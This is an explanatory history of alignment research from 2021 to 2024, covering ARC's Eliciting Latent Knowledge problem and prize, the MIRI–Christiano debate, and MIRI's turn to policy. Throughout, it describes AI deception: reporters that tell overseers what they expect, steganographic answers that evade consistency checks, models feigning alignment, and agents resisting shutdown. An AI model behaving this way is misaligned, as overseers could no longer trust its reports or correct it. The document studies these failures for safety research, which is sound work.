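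One example is an AI system that models the world as atoms where people think of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues considered this a useful illustration but unlikely to happen. Another is a system that predicts how societies behave using principles that don't refer to individuals' beliefs. They were most worried about a messier mismatch, in which parts of a model's computation correspond to no human concept. They noted that large language models already contained many computations that nobody could interpret.

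They did not think that this made ELK impossible. They imagined aliens handing us a program that simulates our universe, along with software that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the program ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but once we could watch it run, we might find ourselves in it within a few years, because the right match would be obvious when we saw it. The difficulty is stating in advance how people would recognise the right match in any model, since we could train a reporter only with such a rule.

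A reader commenting on *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), ARC's announcement of a contest on the problem, suggested avoiding the mismatch by training the model to use human concepts from the start. Another commenter replied that such a model might predict less well, so developers who did not restrict their models this way would outcompete those who did. This commenter thought the idea might still work in practice if the predictions were only slightly worse and developers coordinated, and mentioned that MIRI's "visible thoughts" project was trying something similar. ARC was looking for a method that did not depend on either condition.

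Researchers at MIRI had worked on ontology identification well before ARC existed, and Christiano and colleagues gave them much of the credit for it. The earlier work often dealt with edge cases, and with translating human goals well enough to judge actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. ARC instead wanted a network trained by gradient descent to give clear answers to easy questions, such as where the diamond is. This narrows the problem and provides a test that a proposal can fail.

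### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If the data cannot separate the reporters, training needs some other reason to prefer the honest one. The usual tool is a regulariser, a penalty that training adds to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda R$$

Here $L_{\text{answers}}$ measures how wrong the reporter's answers are, $R$ measures some property of the reporter itself, and $\lambda$ sets how much that property counts. When the two reporters answer the training questions equally well, the one with the smaller $R$ has the lower total loss. ARC therefore looked for an $R$ that is always larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator.

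Preferring the simpler reporter does not always select the direct translator. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to ours, but the size of that dictionary depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues showed this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. They imagined people in this world who cannot see cells, only the number of live cells in each block of a thousand by a thousand. These people believe in objects, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. The predictor simulates the cells, so to answer questions about objects, the direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object. With larger objects, these patterns would grow in proportion to their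 number of cells, while the people's rules for how objects behave would grow more slowly, so beyond some size the human simulator would be the simpler reporter.

A penalty on computation time has a similar problem, because finding a larger pattern in the grid takes longer. But Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this one. The direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, whereas the human simulator must reason from the footage to its causes, which can be extremely slow. Training on many hard puzzles might therefore make the direct translator faster than the human simulator. The direct translator would have to be able to solve these puzzles quickly, which rules out some hard ones. If the answer depends on an encrypted message, for example, neither reporter can find it. Christiano and colleagues could not show that a suitable set of puzzles always exists,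 so the penalty failed their worst-case standard, but they did not show that it would fail in practice.

ARC also considered a subtler penalty, for reporters that rely on the later stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the final video last, and the human simulator needs that video to predict what a person would think. The direct translator can answer earlier, once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond.

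This penalty fails against a careful thief who will take the diamond only if he can do so undetected. He first tampers with the camera so well that no one will notice. At that moment, the predictor has not yet determined whether he will go through with the theft, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can then answer "safe". It answers before an honest reporter could determine whether the diamond is safe, so it receives a smaller penalty.

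Christiano and colleagues also considered what to do if somebody had to deploy a powerful system with very little preparation. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust any plan if even one reporter described tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later is most likely imitating people, so a reporter that raises an alarm no person would raise should be believed. They thought this might work for cases like the vault, but expected it to fail for large models that search for their own ways to achieve a goal.

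### The prize

ARC opened ELK to the public in a prize contest at the start of 2022. An entrant could win $5,000 by proposing a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had published, even if a new one could defeat it. If ARC published another counterexample during the contest, later entries had to survive that one too. ARC offered up to $50,000 for an idea that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new insight to break. ARC also gave a total of $11,000 to four people for earlier proposals.

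The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the 30 proposals that 25 people submitted before 14 January. Eight of these people shared $70,000. ARC had received 197 proposals by the February deadline. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging a little under $8,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize.

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered. This overlap is weak evidence that the list of possible approaches is nearly complete, because all the entrants started from the same report and list of counterexamples.

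ARC gave prizes to proposals that forced it to assume something worse about the world, and honourable mentions to those it could defeat with assumptions it had already made. One honourable mention went to the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary with what is actually happening. If the same video can come from a safe diamond or a stolen one, the human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the direct translator distinguishes them. But a dishonest reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video, so its answers vary just as much without telling us what happened to the diamond.

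Other entrants tried to rule out random answers by making the reporter useful to another AI system. A second model has to do some task using only the reporter's answers, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter gets more reward if the second model succeeds. The simplest way for the reporter to cheat is steganography, which here means hiding information in the wording of false answers.

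Some entrants closed this channel by restricting the form of the answers and checking them against each other. ARC replied that a reporter could still hide information in its answers about facts that the footage does not settle. The reporter could make up events on the dark side of the moon. Even if irrelevant questions are excluded, the footage leaves many facts about the room unsettled once someone may have tampered with the camera. Whether anyone tampered with it is one of these facts, so the reporter might answer that question falsely to encode part of the hidden information. It is not clear that a reporter could do this efficiently while passing the consistency checks, but ARC had to assume that it sometimes could, so it gave these proposals prizes.

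Another group of entries relied on continuity. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. He takes one second on the first attempt and halves his time on each later one, until on the tenth the whole movement falls between two frames. The human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe" on the tenth attempt, while the direct translator's answers hardly change. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly.

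This penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is the change in the predictor's internal state. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence changes the state very little but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump. ARC knew of no definition of continuity that avoided this problem and still favoured the honest reporter.

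The entry closest to what many machine-learning researchers expect was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last. For the simplest predictor, honest translation may also be the easiest policy for the reporter to learn. The reporter then needs only a small update at each step, while becoming a human simulator would take a larger one. ARC replied that a predictor might begin to use a second, very different way of predicting alongside the first. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor that had tracked moving objects might also begin to simulate individual cells. An honest reporter would then have to learn an entirely new translation at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part would be a smaller change. The reporter would end up honest about only part of what the predictor knows.

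Many of these counterexamples rest on the assumption that imitating a person is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. This is plausible for a very large predictor with alien concepts. If it is false for the systems developers actually build, several of the rejected proposals could work. The contest did not test whether the assumption holds for those systems.

### Why ARC wanted a notion of explanation

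In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists. After the contest, Xu put the chance of a full solution at perhaps one in three. These are two people's guesses, so the difference does not show that ARC had become more pessimistic. Xu wrote in a comment on the results that, in about nine months of work, ARC had mostly ruled out that a simple trick would solve ELK but had found no fundamental obstacle. He expected to keep aiming at the worst case until ARC found such an obstacle or had gone a long time without progress.

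One commenter thought ARC was mistaken to insist on a method that works for all models, because this excluded the most promising directions. The commenter argued that training data always leave many possible models open, so any solution must use some fact about how the model is built, and no such fact holds for every model. Soares, at MIRI, objected more broadly that plans like ARC's missed the hard part of alignment.

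ARC's own best lead in 2021 had come from checking a reporter's answers across many situations. In one example, a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some of the vault's plans repeatedly read one memory location, which looks harmless but is the first step in hacking the camera. The predictor gives these plans a 49 per cent chance of hacking the camera and a 1 per cent chance of stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe on camera about half the time. People notice the repeated reading but not its purpose, and they would put both chances at 1 per cent.

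The direct translator reports hacking in about 49 per cent of these cases and a successful defence in about 1 per cent, and the two events are unrelated. The human simulator gives the answers a human would infer from how often the diamond looks safe. To a human, hacking and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, and either one is enough, so the simulator reports each in about a quarter of all cases and almost never both at once. If events this common were unrelated, they would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases. Someone who compares many answers could notice the gap and suspect that the reporter is reasoning backwards from the video.

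But a dishonest reporter can learn to pass this check too. It can start from the human simulator's answers, look for pairs of events that seem suspiciously linked, and adjust its answers to hide the link. To adjust them in the right direction, it must know where people's beliefs are wrong. A model only twice the size of the human one might be enough for that, while the predictor could be a trillion times larger. Cheating would then take far fewer resources than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues called this argument far from watertight but could not rule it out.

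The two reporters still differ in why their answers are consistent. The direct translator reads out the predictor's own variables, which are already consistent, while the human simulator searches for a consistent story. A training method that could trace the reason for this consistency could favor reporters that get it from the predictor. Such a method would be hard to cheat, because a strategy for looking consistent would be part of the reason it traced.

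For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A reporter and predictor might satisfy this expectation because one neuron represents the diamond being there at ten minutes, another represents it being there at eleven, and a large weight connects them. This is a short explanation of why the expectation is satisfied. The longest explanation, which is always available, is to run the whole computation on many inputs and find that the pattern holds. Christiano and colleagues hoped that honest reporters would have shorter explanations than dishonest ones, so that training could favour honest reporters by penalising long explanations.

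ARC's researchers said this was probably the approach that excited them most, but they could not define a "reason". It might be a way to verify that a model probably has some property, or a chain of small local relationships that adds up to a larger one. They expected to run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers had studied for years, and hoped that the concrete task of telling two known reporters apart would give them a new way to approach those problems. ARC had started out looking for an algorithm, and its next step was the sort of work that MIRI called deconfusion.

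Late in 2022, ARC published a paper on formalising a rule for reasoning without proof, and described this as an open problem "currently central" to its approach to ELK. It planned to use explanations to flag outputs that a model produces for an unusual reason, which it called mechanistic anomaly detection. A later overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, describes most of the approaches in the 2021 report as alternatives that ARC no longer pursues.

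## 2021–2022: MIRI's pessimism about every plan, and Christiano's reply

While ARC was collecting proposals for ELK, MIRI had no main project. Malo Bourgon, by then its chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI spent part of 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans. It gave small-scale support to agent foundations and the remains of the 2017 programme, explored other ideas, and helped set up an office for other groups working on AI risk. Researchers chose their own topics without needing approval from Yudkowsky or Soares.

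In 2021 and 2022, MIRI's leaders also explained publicly why they expected almost everyone's plans to fail. The failure of their own programme was only part of the reason. In 2014, before he ran MIRI, Soares had reportedly put the chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5 per cent. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico where important people in the field seemed willing to cooperate. He lost that hope when the politics got worse and he decided that these people understood the problem less well than he had thought. Pessimism varied within MIRI. Five of its researchers answered a survey in 2021 and put the chance that humanity would fail at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

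### The conversations and "Death With Dignity"

From November 2021, MIRI published logs of long chats and emails between Yudkowsky and more hopeful researchers, including Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. MIRI ended the series with a discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky, then invited readers to question the main participants.

In one early log, someone asked Yudkowsky how he would redirect the field's researchers if he could give them orders, and he said at first that he didn't know. He thought almost everyone in AI safety was avoiding the hard problems in favour of projects that were sure to end in a publishable paper. He made a partial exception for Christiano, who he said was at least trying to have foundational ideas, though Yudkowsky considered them all wrong. With ten more people like Christiano, he said, something might go right. Yudkowsky wanted to run machine-learning experiments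 with trusted staff and keep the results unpublished, but he did not know how to set this up.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought that alignment was hard and that powerful AI could be catastrophic. They argued mostly about how fast AI would transform the world, which affects how much researchers can learn before a mistake becomes fatal. Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study a series of increasingly capable systems. Yudkowsky expected a sharp jump, which would leave few systems that were both relevant and safe to study.

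On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". One reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), restates his claim that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. According to the reply, he also claims that people should still maximise the log odds of survival, by thinking of the task as dying with dignity. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and log odds are the logarithm of the odds. Every doubling of the odds adds the same amount on this scale, so even someone with almost no hope has a reason to work. For example, raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent counts about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent.

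The date confused people. The title was a joke, and so was the last answer, in which Yudkowsky half pretended that he had not meant the rest, though he had. MIRI had not adopted a new strategy, and it did not require its staff to share his outlook. His practical advice was to stop choosing plans that work only if several optimistic assumptions are true.

### Three arguments that evidence could count against

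Yudkowsky gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a list of 43 points. He set a low bar for success, accepting any powerful system that could do one decisive piece of engineering with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he claimed that nobody would find the textbook's simple methods in time, because the first serious failure with a dangerous system would kill everyone.

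One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that many of a superintelligence's alignment problems will appear only in highly capable systems. For example, a system needs considerable ability to deceive its programmers by deliberately looking more aligned than it is. If this problem appears about as early as the typical one, about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after it. Yudkowsky granted that researchers could produce some of the later problems early, on purpose, but he thought this would be enough only if they foresaw all the dangerous ones, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on the real versions. Researchers can test part of this argument by inducing a failure in a small model, fixing it, and checking whether the fix still works in a larger one. Repeated success would weaken the argument, though Yudkowsky could reply that none of the models was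 dangerous.

A second argument is that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Training corrects a model's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but nothing corrects a goal that fits every training case and differs from the intended goal elsewhere. ARC's human simulator is an example. Yudkowsky also thought that general problem-solving has a simple core that training can find, while alignment has none. His argument implies that a system in very unfamiliar conditions will often remain skilful but pursue something its developers did not want. Evidence that skill and intended behaviour usually carry over or break down together would weaken the argument.

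The third concerns corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An agent with almost any goal will achieve less of it after someone switches it off, so an agent that reasons well about its goal has a reason to resist. Yudkowsky reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow a shutdown without trying to cause one. Finding such a formula would refute part of this argument, while MIRI's failure to find one is weaker evidence in the argument's favor, because few people had tried.

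He also thought the AI safety field had no way of recognising real progress, so he expected another billion dollars of funding to produce mostly noise.

### Soares on ELK and on MIRI's own theory

Soares called the expected jump the "sharp left turn", the point at which a system's abilities begin to generalise widely and its alignment does not follow. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he wrote that he was pessimistic in large part because almost nobody was working on the parts of the problem that seemed central to him, and not because he thought it extraordinarily difficult technically.

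In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares then went through the field's plans one by one, warning that he was probably misunderstanding some of them. His understanding of ELK came from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand it. In this version, developers train a reporter alongside the main model that warns them when the model begins to consider deception, so that they can train the deception away.

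The first of Soares's two objections was that the model's new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Humans owe most of their technology to culture and textbooks, not to changes in their genes, and an AI system might likewise gain abilities by its own learning. Developers might then be unable to correct bad behaviour simply by showing it to the training process.

The second was that the model's concepts might change too quickly for the reporter to keep up. Soares compared this to scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scientists learn to decode what an animal sees, and their tools work well up to the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools cannot interpret its thoughts about topology. A reporter that did keep up would have to be extremely capable itself, and developers would need some way to keep it honest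 through its own sharp left turn.

ARC had already considered something close to the second objection in its counterexample of a predictor that adopts a very different way of predicting. The objection is a reason to think that ELK is hard. ARC accepted that it is, and Christiano replied that the objection amounted to saying that ARC might not solve the problem. The first objection goes further, because ARC posed ELK for a model trained by gradient descent, so a solution might not cover knowledge that the model acquires in some other way.

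Soares was more sympathetic to agent foundations, but no more hopeful about it. He thought that Garrabrant, Kosoy and a few others whom MIRI supported had identified poorly understood aspects of cognition, and that success would help people understand how to aim any mind, even after a sharp left turn. But he expected this research to take a century at the previous decade's rate of progress. He thought early breakthroughs might shorten that, or that fifty people might succeed, rather than the three to six then trying. He said he had worked on the problem himself for a few years and failed.

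In a footnote, Soares counted about three MIRI-supported approaches that addressed part of the hard problem, and one or two others that might. About two more could make systems slightly safer if someone else solved the central difficulty. At least nine, including ELK, seemed to him to assume the problem away or depend on avoiding it. MIRI's work unsurprisingly comes out well here because, as Soares pointed out, MIRI funded or offered to fund almost everyone whose original work he thought would help if it succeeded. His list is better evidence of what he considered the central problem than of which group was making progress. It also shows that, two years before MIRI closed its agent-foundations team, MIRI's executive director thought the team was working on the right subject but expected the results to come far too late.

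### What Christiano granted and what he denied

Two weeks after Yudkowsky's list, Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also thought there might be no agreed warning beforehand. He expected the world to become unrecognisable within years, possibly months, of AI having a large effect on it. He thought many alignment projects did not address the key difficulties, and he endorsed maximising log odds over betting on one lucky assumption.

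Christiano's first disagreement was about what "the first critical try" implies. He accepted that people must get alignment right the first time it is critical, but thought they could learn about it from experiments and failures before then. Researchers had toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) that they could not yet meet, and theoretical questions they could not yet answer. These gave them something to work on and a way to notice that they had not succeeded. He worried that developers could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to do this work. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

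Christiano still wanted a clearer plan in advance. He thought no existing plan had a high chance of working without a lot of changes, but that if the problem turned out to be severe and emerged quickly, people would be in a much better position if they started from a plan that could work on paper. His own research focused on the worst case, but he thought much of humanity's chance of survival lay in easier cases. He also expected AI systems to become useful for alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous.

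Christiano did not accept MIRI's experience as strong evidence that alignment is difficult. Society had spent very little effort on alignment, and he thought MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. He therefore saw MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility as weak evidence about whether corrigibility was possible.

Yudkowsky had written that nobody else could have produced his list. Christiano replied that the ELK report contained at least ten difficulties of the same kind and severity, about half of them the same as Yudkowsky's. One concerns the penalty on slow reporters. Suppose training produces a reporter that itself searches for a good way to answer questions. If a slow, dishonest method is easier to find than a fast, honest one, the reporter could save time overall by using the dishonest method, and a penalty on its total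 running time would favour dishonesty.

### Does the hard part arrive suddenly, and can anyone study it first?

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected a first dangerous system that people would have to get right, but they disagreed about how different it would be from the last safe one. Yudkowsky thought that training in safe conditions would have to generalise across a large gap. Christiano answered that nobody needs to build AI that way, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

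Like Soares in 2018, Yudkowsky drew on human evolution, which he called the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. In his account, people remained fairly well aligned with reproduction even after they invented farming, but contraception and much else then arrived in one burst, too fast for natural selection to respond. Christiano considered animal breeding a better comparison, since developers can deliberately shape training. He guessed that people bred for friendliness and corrigibility would probably keep those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and smartest of them ran the breeding, he thought the process might not break down until far beyond present human abilities. Human evolution actually happened but nobody steered it, while Christiano's steered version is a thought experiment. One reader who agreed with almost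 all of Christiano's list was unsure how that experiment would turn out.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on whether anyone can study the hard part in advance. Yudkowsky allowed that researchers could create early versions of later problems, but expected a fix found in a toy setting to break inside a superintelligence. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception early, and that solving it would let them see and work on the problems hidden behind it. If they fail to solve it, he argued, those other problems make no difference because the outcome is already fatal. His reply depends on researchers being able to tell that they have solved deception, which they cannot learn from good behaviour in tests.

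The size of the gap affects the two research aims differently. If abilities grow gradually and mostly through training, developers can update an ELK reporter along with the model, and the slow work on agent foundations has less to add. If abilities arrive suddenly through the system's own learning, developers may have no chance to update the reporter. A theory of minds in general would still apply if it were already finished.

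Soares warned that he did not expect much more advance evidence than people already had, which makes his view hard to test on systems that are safe to study. In a discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), one commenter thought Christiano's predictions had been somewhat better than Yudkowsky's, but recalled that Christiano had lost a bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter also reported that Christiano now gave a slow takeoff only a 40 per cent chance, a second-hand figure that concerns economic growth. A faster takeoff would leave less time to study trained models, but it would not show that a system's abilities can generalise without its intended goals doing so.

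## 2023–2024: MIRI turns to policy and closes its agent-foundations team

By the end of 2022, MIRI's leaders had little hope for any technical alignment plan, including their own, and MIRI still had no main project. In 2023 it made policy its main project. Bourgon took charge that year, on a trial basis from February and officially from June, and Soares became president. When MIRI announced the change in October, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. Rising concern about AI had since opened some political paths, and he thought Bourgon could make better use of them than he could.

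Bourgon set out the new direction in January 2024, in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. It had also become a little more hopeful that governments might stop anyone from building smarter-than-human AI in the meantime.

### Why MIRI put more hope in governments

MIRI had long put more hope in a technical solution, despite the lack of progress, because it was so obviously difficult to get governments to agree to a halt and then enforce it. It had also been wary of publicity. In the discussion of the October announcement, a staff member recalled that the prevailing view at MIRI had long been that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite people and make them go faster. MIRI had similar worries in 2018, when it stopped publishing its research by default.

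Several events in 2023 changed MIRI's mind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reportedly gained 100 million users within two months, according to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. These staff already thought AGI might come soon, and they now found it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying system with few or no further advances in algorithms.

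In March 2023, Yudkowsky published an article in TIME that called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by international agreement. It was the magazine's most viewed web page for a week, and Stewart (2024) wrote in *April 2024 Newsletter* that it led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. MIRI was pleasantly surprised to find that many people who knew nothing about the subject responded sensibly, because it was used to people in the technology industry dismissing its arguments.

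The article also caused some trouble because Yudkowsky had written that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and MIRI did not foresee how readers would take this. Gretta Duleba, who helped edit the article and later became MIRI's communications manager, said she was comfortable calling the wording a mistake.

Prominent AI researchers also began to speak up. Bourgon thought the public statements of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, had been pivotal. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December, Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a forum in the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking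 each guest how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

These events are good evidence that influential people had become willing to discuss extinction, but weaker evidence that governments would agree to a halt. The one-sentence statement did not call for a halt, and some of its best-known signatories ran the companies building the most advanced systems. Bourgon himself wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

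His argument therefore compares two small chances without considering how much MIRI could raise each. Suppose a treaty has a 5 per cent chance, which MIRI's campaigning could raise by a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose a theory of agency has only a 1 per cent chance of arriving in time, but nearly all of that chance depends on a few people MIRI employs. MIRI would then do more good by funding the theory, even though the treaty is more likely. No one knows whether the real numbers look like this, but the omission matters because MIRI has two decades of experience in research and hardly any in politics.

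### Three objectives and a forecast

MIRI listed its objectives as policy, communications and research. Its policy goal was for the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless or malicious hands. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. Its communications work would support the policy goal by making the subject easier to discuss openly.

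Bourgon expected research to be a lower priority than the other two, and part of it would now support them. He wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic that technical alignment work would have time to succeed if policy failed to give the field more time. He also wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding its research team, but it closed one of those programmes less than six months later.

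The update includes a forecast that helps explain the hurry. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away they expected AGI to be, as defined in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, and most said less than ten. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one researcher who said 52.

A median of nine years from late 2023 falls in 2032, somewhat sooner than MIRI's researchers had expected in 2017. If agent foundations needed the century that Soares had estimated, nine years would be enough for less than a tenth of the work, and even the 52 years that one researcher gave would be enough for only about half.

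### The dissent in the footnotes

MIRI published a long objection to its own strategy in a footnote headed "Lisa comments". The writer was Lisa Thiergart, a computer scientist whom MIRI had hired in 2023 to manage its research. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but she thought its comparative advantage over the medium and long term was research. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people for empirical work.

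Thiergart wanted MIRI to redirect its research towards technical work that would help regulators, such as research on safety standards. She thought MIRI could draw on its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for this work. One open question was how to base regulation on scientifically sound measurements of AI systems. She considered this question a priority for at least the next one or two years, and thought organisations outside the AI companies should help answer it.

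MIRI planned to address the public, largely with philosophical arguments. Thiergart saw a greater need for technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, that would convince government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected more from a research consensus and from influencing the companies than from large regulatory victories in the next one to three years.

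MIRI followed part of this advice. By April 2024 it was recruiting for a new team working on the technical side of regulation, which Thiergart and the researcher Peter Barnett had started. MIRI didn't find a place on the team for the agent-foundations researchers.

MIRI's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, had the other reservation. They believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to become smarter first, for example through uploading (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), and then work out alignment. Soares proposed that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on enhancing human intelligence instead, partly because regulators might find it hard to tell when AI research had become safe to resume. He also thought that enhancing people was much less risky and that it was clearer what would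 count as success.

One reader thought uploading was decades away and that selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades or generations. Others replied that editing many genes at once could work sooner. But a modified embryo still has to grow up before it can do research, so this route would take at least about two decades, more than twice the median forecast, and therefore depends on a halt. Another reader objected to uploading on moral grounds, because whoever owned the computer would have absolute power over the person running on it.

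MIRI did not plan to work on enhancement itself. One staff member thought it would make more sense to encourage others to do so.

### The team leaves

MIRI (2024) announced in its 14 June newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI capabilities advanced, they had grown more pessimistic about this kind of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes" and had moved on to other priorities.

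MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it independent under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity lends a project its legal status and administration, and receives donations that it can spend only on that project. MIRI already did this for AI Impacts, a research group. The leaders decided that parting ways made the most sense, though MIRI gave no reason in the newsletter for preferring this to the alternatives. MIRI praised the team there for "some stellar work" and a true attempt at one of the most important problems of the time.

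Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical directions were most promising, so by October 2023 the board had given each of them a separate research budget, in addition to the research MIRI funded as an organisation. This arrangement probably made the agent-foundations team vulnerable, because a team that depends on particular leaders can lose its support when they lose hope, even if others at the institute still value its work.

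On 8 August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" its agent-foundations team as part of its change of strategy, and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and he then had to apply for grants and look for work. He had not yet found funding, so he asked readers to support him through Patreon.

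Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to carry on with roughly the same research. He would work mainly on the tiling problem, which asks how an agent can trust a successor that it builds or turns itself into. He pointed out that the successor need not be a copy, as long as it keeps the properties that matter for safety. The hard part is trusting a successor that is at least as intelligent as the agent and whose actions the agent cannot predict in detail.

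He was glad to be able to work more openly, as his time at MIRI had left him feeling burned out about highly secretive research. The researchers had always had the idea that something would happen if they came up with a good enough result, but he was unclear about what. He also thought secrecy slowed research considerably by cutting off feedback, though some people at MIRI disagreed. If he was right, MIRI's secrecy policy had contributed to the slow progress that MIRI gave as its reason for ending the work. It is hard to say by how much, since the team had published a good deal, including *Embedded Agency* and Cartesian frames.

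### Would a pause not make the work worth funding?

The newsletter started an argument on LessWrong. One commenter understood why agent foundations no longer fitted an organisation that campaigned for a pause, but not why MIRI would refuse even to sponsor it. The commenter argued that a pause is useful because people can do something with the extra time. If certain problems must be solved before anyone can safely build a superintelligence, then an organisation that wants a pause should want somebody working on them. The commenter thought this was true even if the plan was to wait for smarter people, who would benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

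Another commenter described the benefit of a delay as roughly its length times the rate at which researchers gain useful insights during it. By this reasoning, delaying AGI by a year achieves little if nobody learns anything that year, and a campaigner who lengthens the delay but reduces the rate may gain nothing.

Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications and usually commented in a personal capacity, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. He said its leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, though he himself thought it was good on balance that the work existed. He sorted projects into four groups, by whether they were alignment work and whether they would be valuable without a pause or given one, and said MIRI was open to projects in all four if they were promising and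 suited it.

He left the boxes empty. A reader asked what sort of alignment work might go in them, and whether "valuable" meant good enough that anyone should do it or good enough to meet MIRI's own high bar. Bensinger's position is consistent if MIRI has better uses for its money and attention, such as campaigning, and can leave worthwhile research to others.

MIRI is less able to use this defence than most campaigners. Soares said in 2022 that MIRI was already supporting, or had offered to support, almost everyone whose work he thought would help. If he was right, there was hardly anybody else to leave the research to. MIRI could still answer that a short pause would not help work that needs a century, and that a long one would be better spent on making people smarter. The second answer fits the views of Soares and Yudkowsky, but Bensinger did not rely on it in his reply.

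A shortage of money does not explain the decision. In December 2024, MIRI projected year-end reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, against spending of about $5.6 million that year (MIRI, 2024). It planned to grow, and it did not know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for campaigning. But fiscal sponsorship would have cost MIRI little, since the team would have raised its own funds.

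Some people who cared about the research came to think the separation was good for it. One had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that the field should have this kind of theory ready for when AI systems could speed up research. After talking to the team, this person decided that the researchers would be better off in their own institution, where they could raise money, set their own agendas and control their own budget, than in one that had little hope for their work. Another commenter thought the team might now attract donors who disliked MIRI's politics, and that MIRI could take more risks in public without affecting the team.

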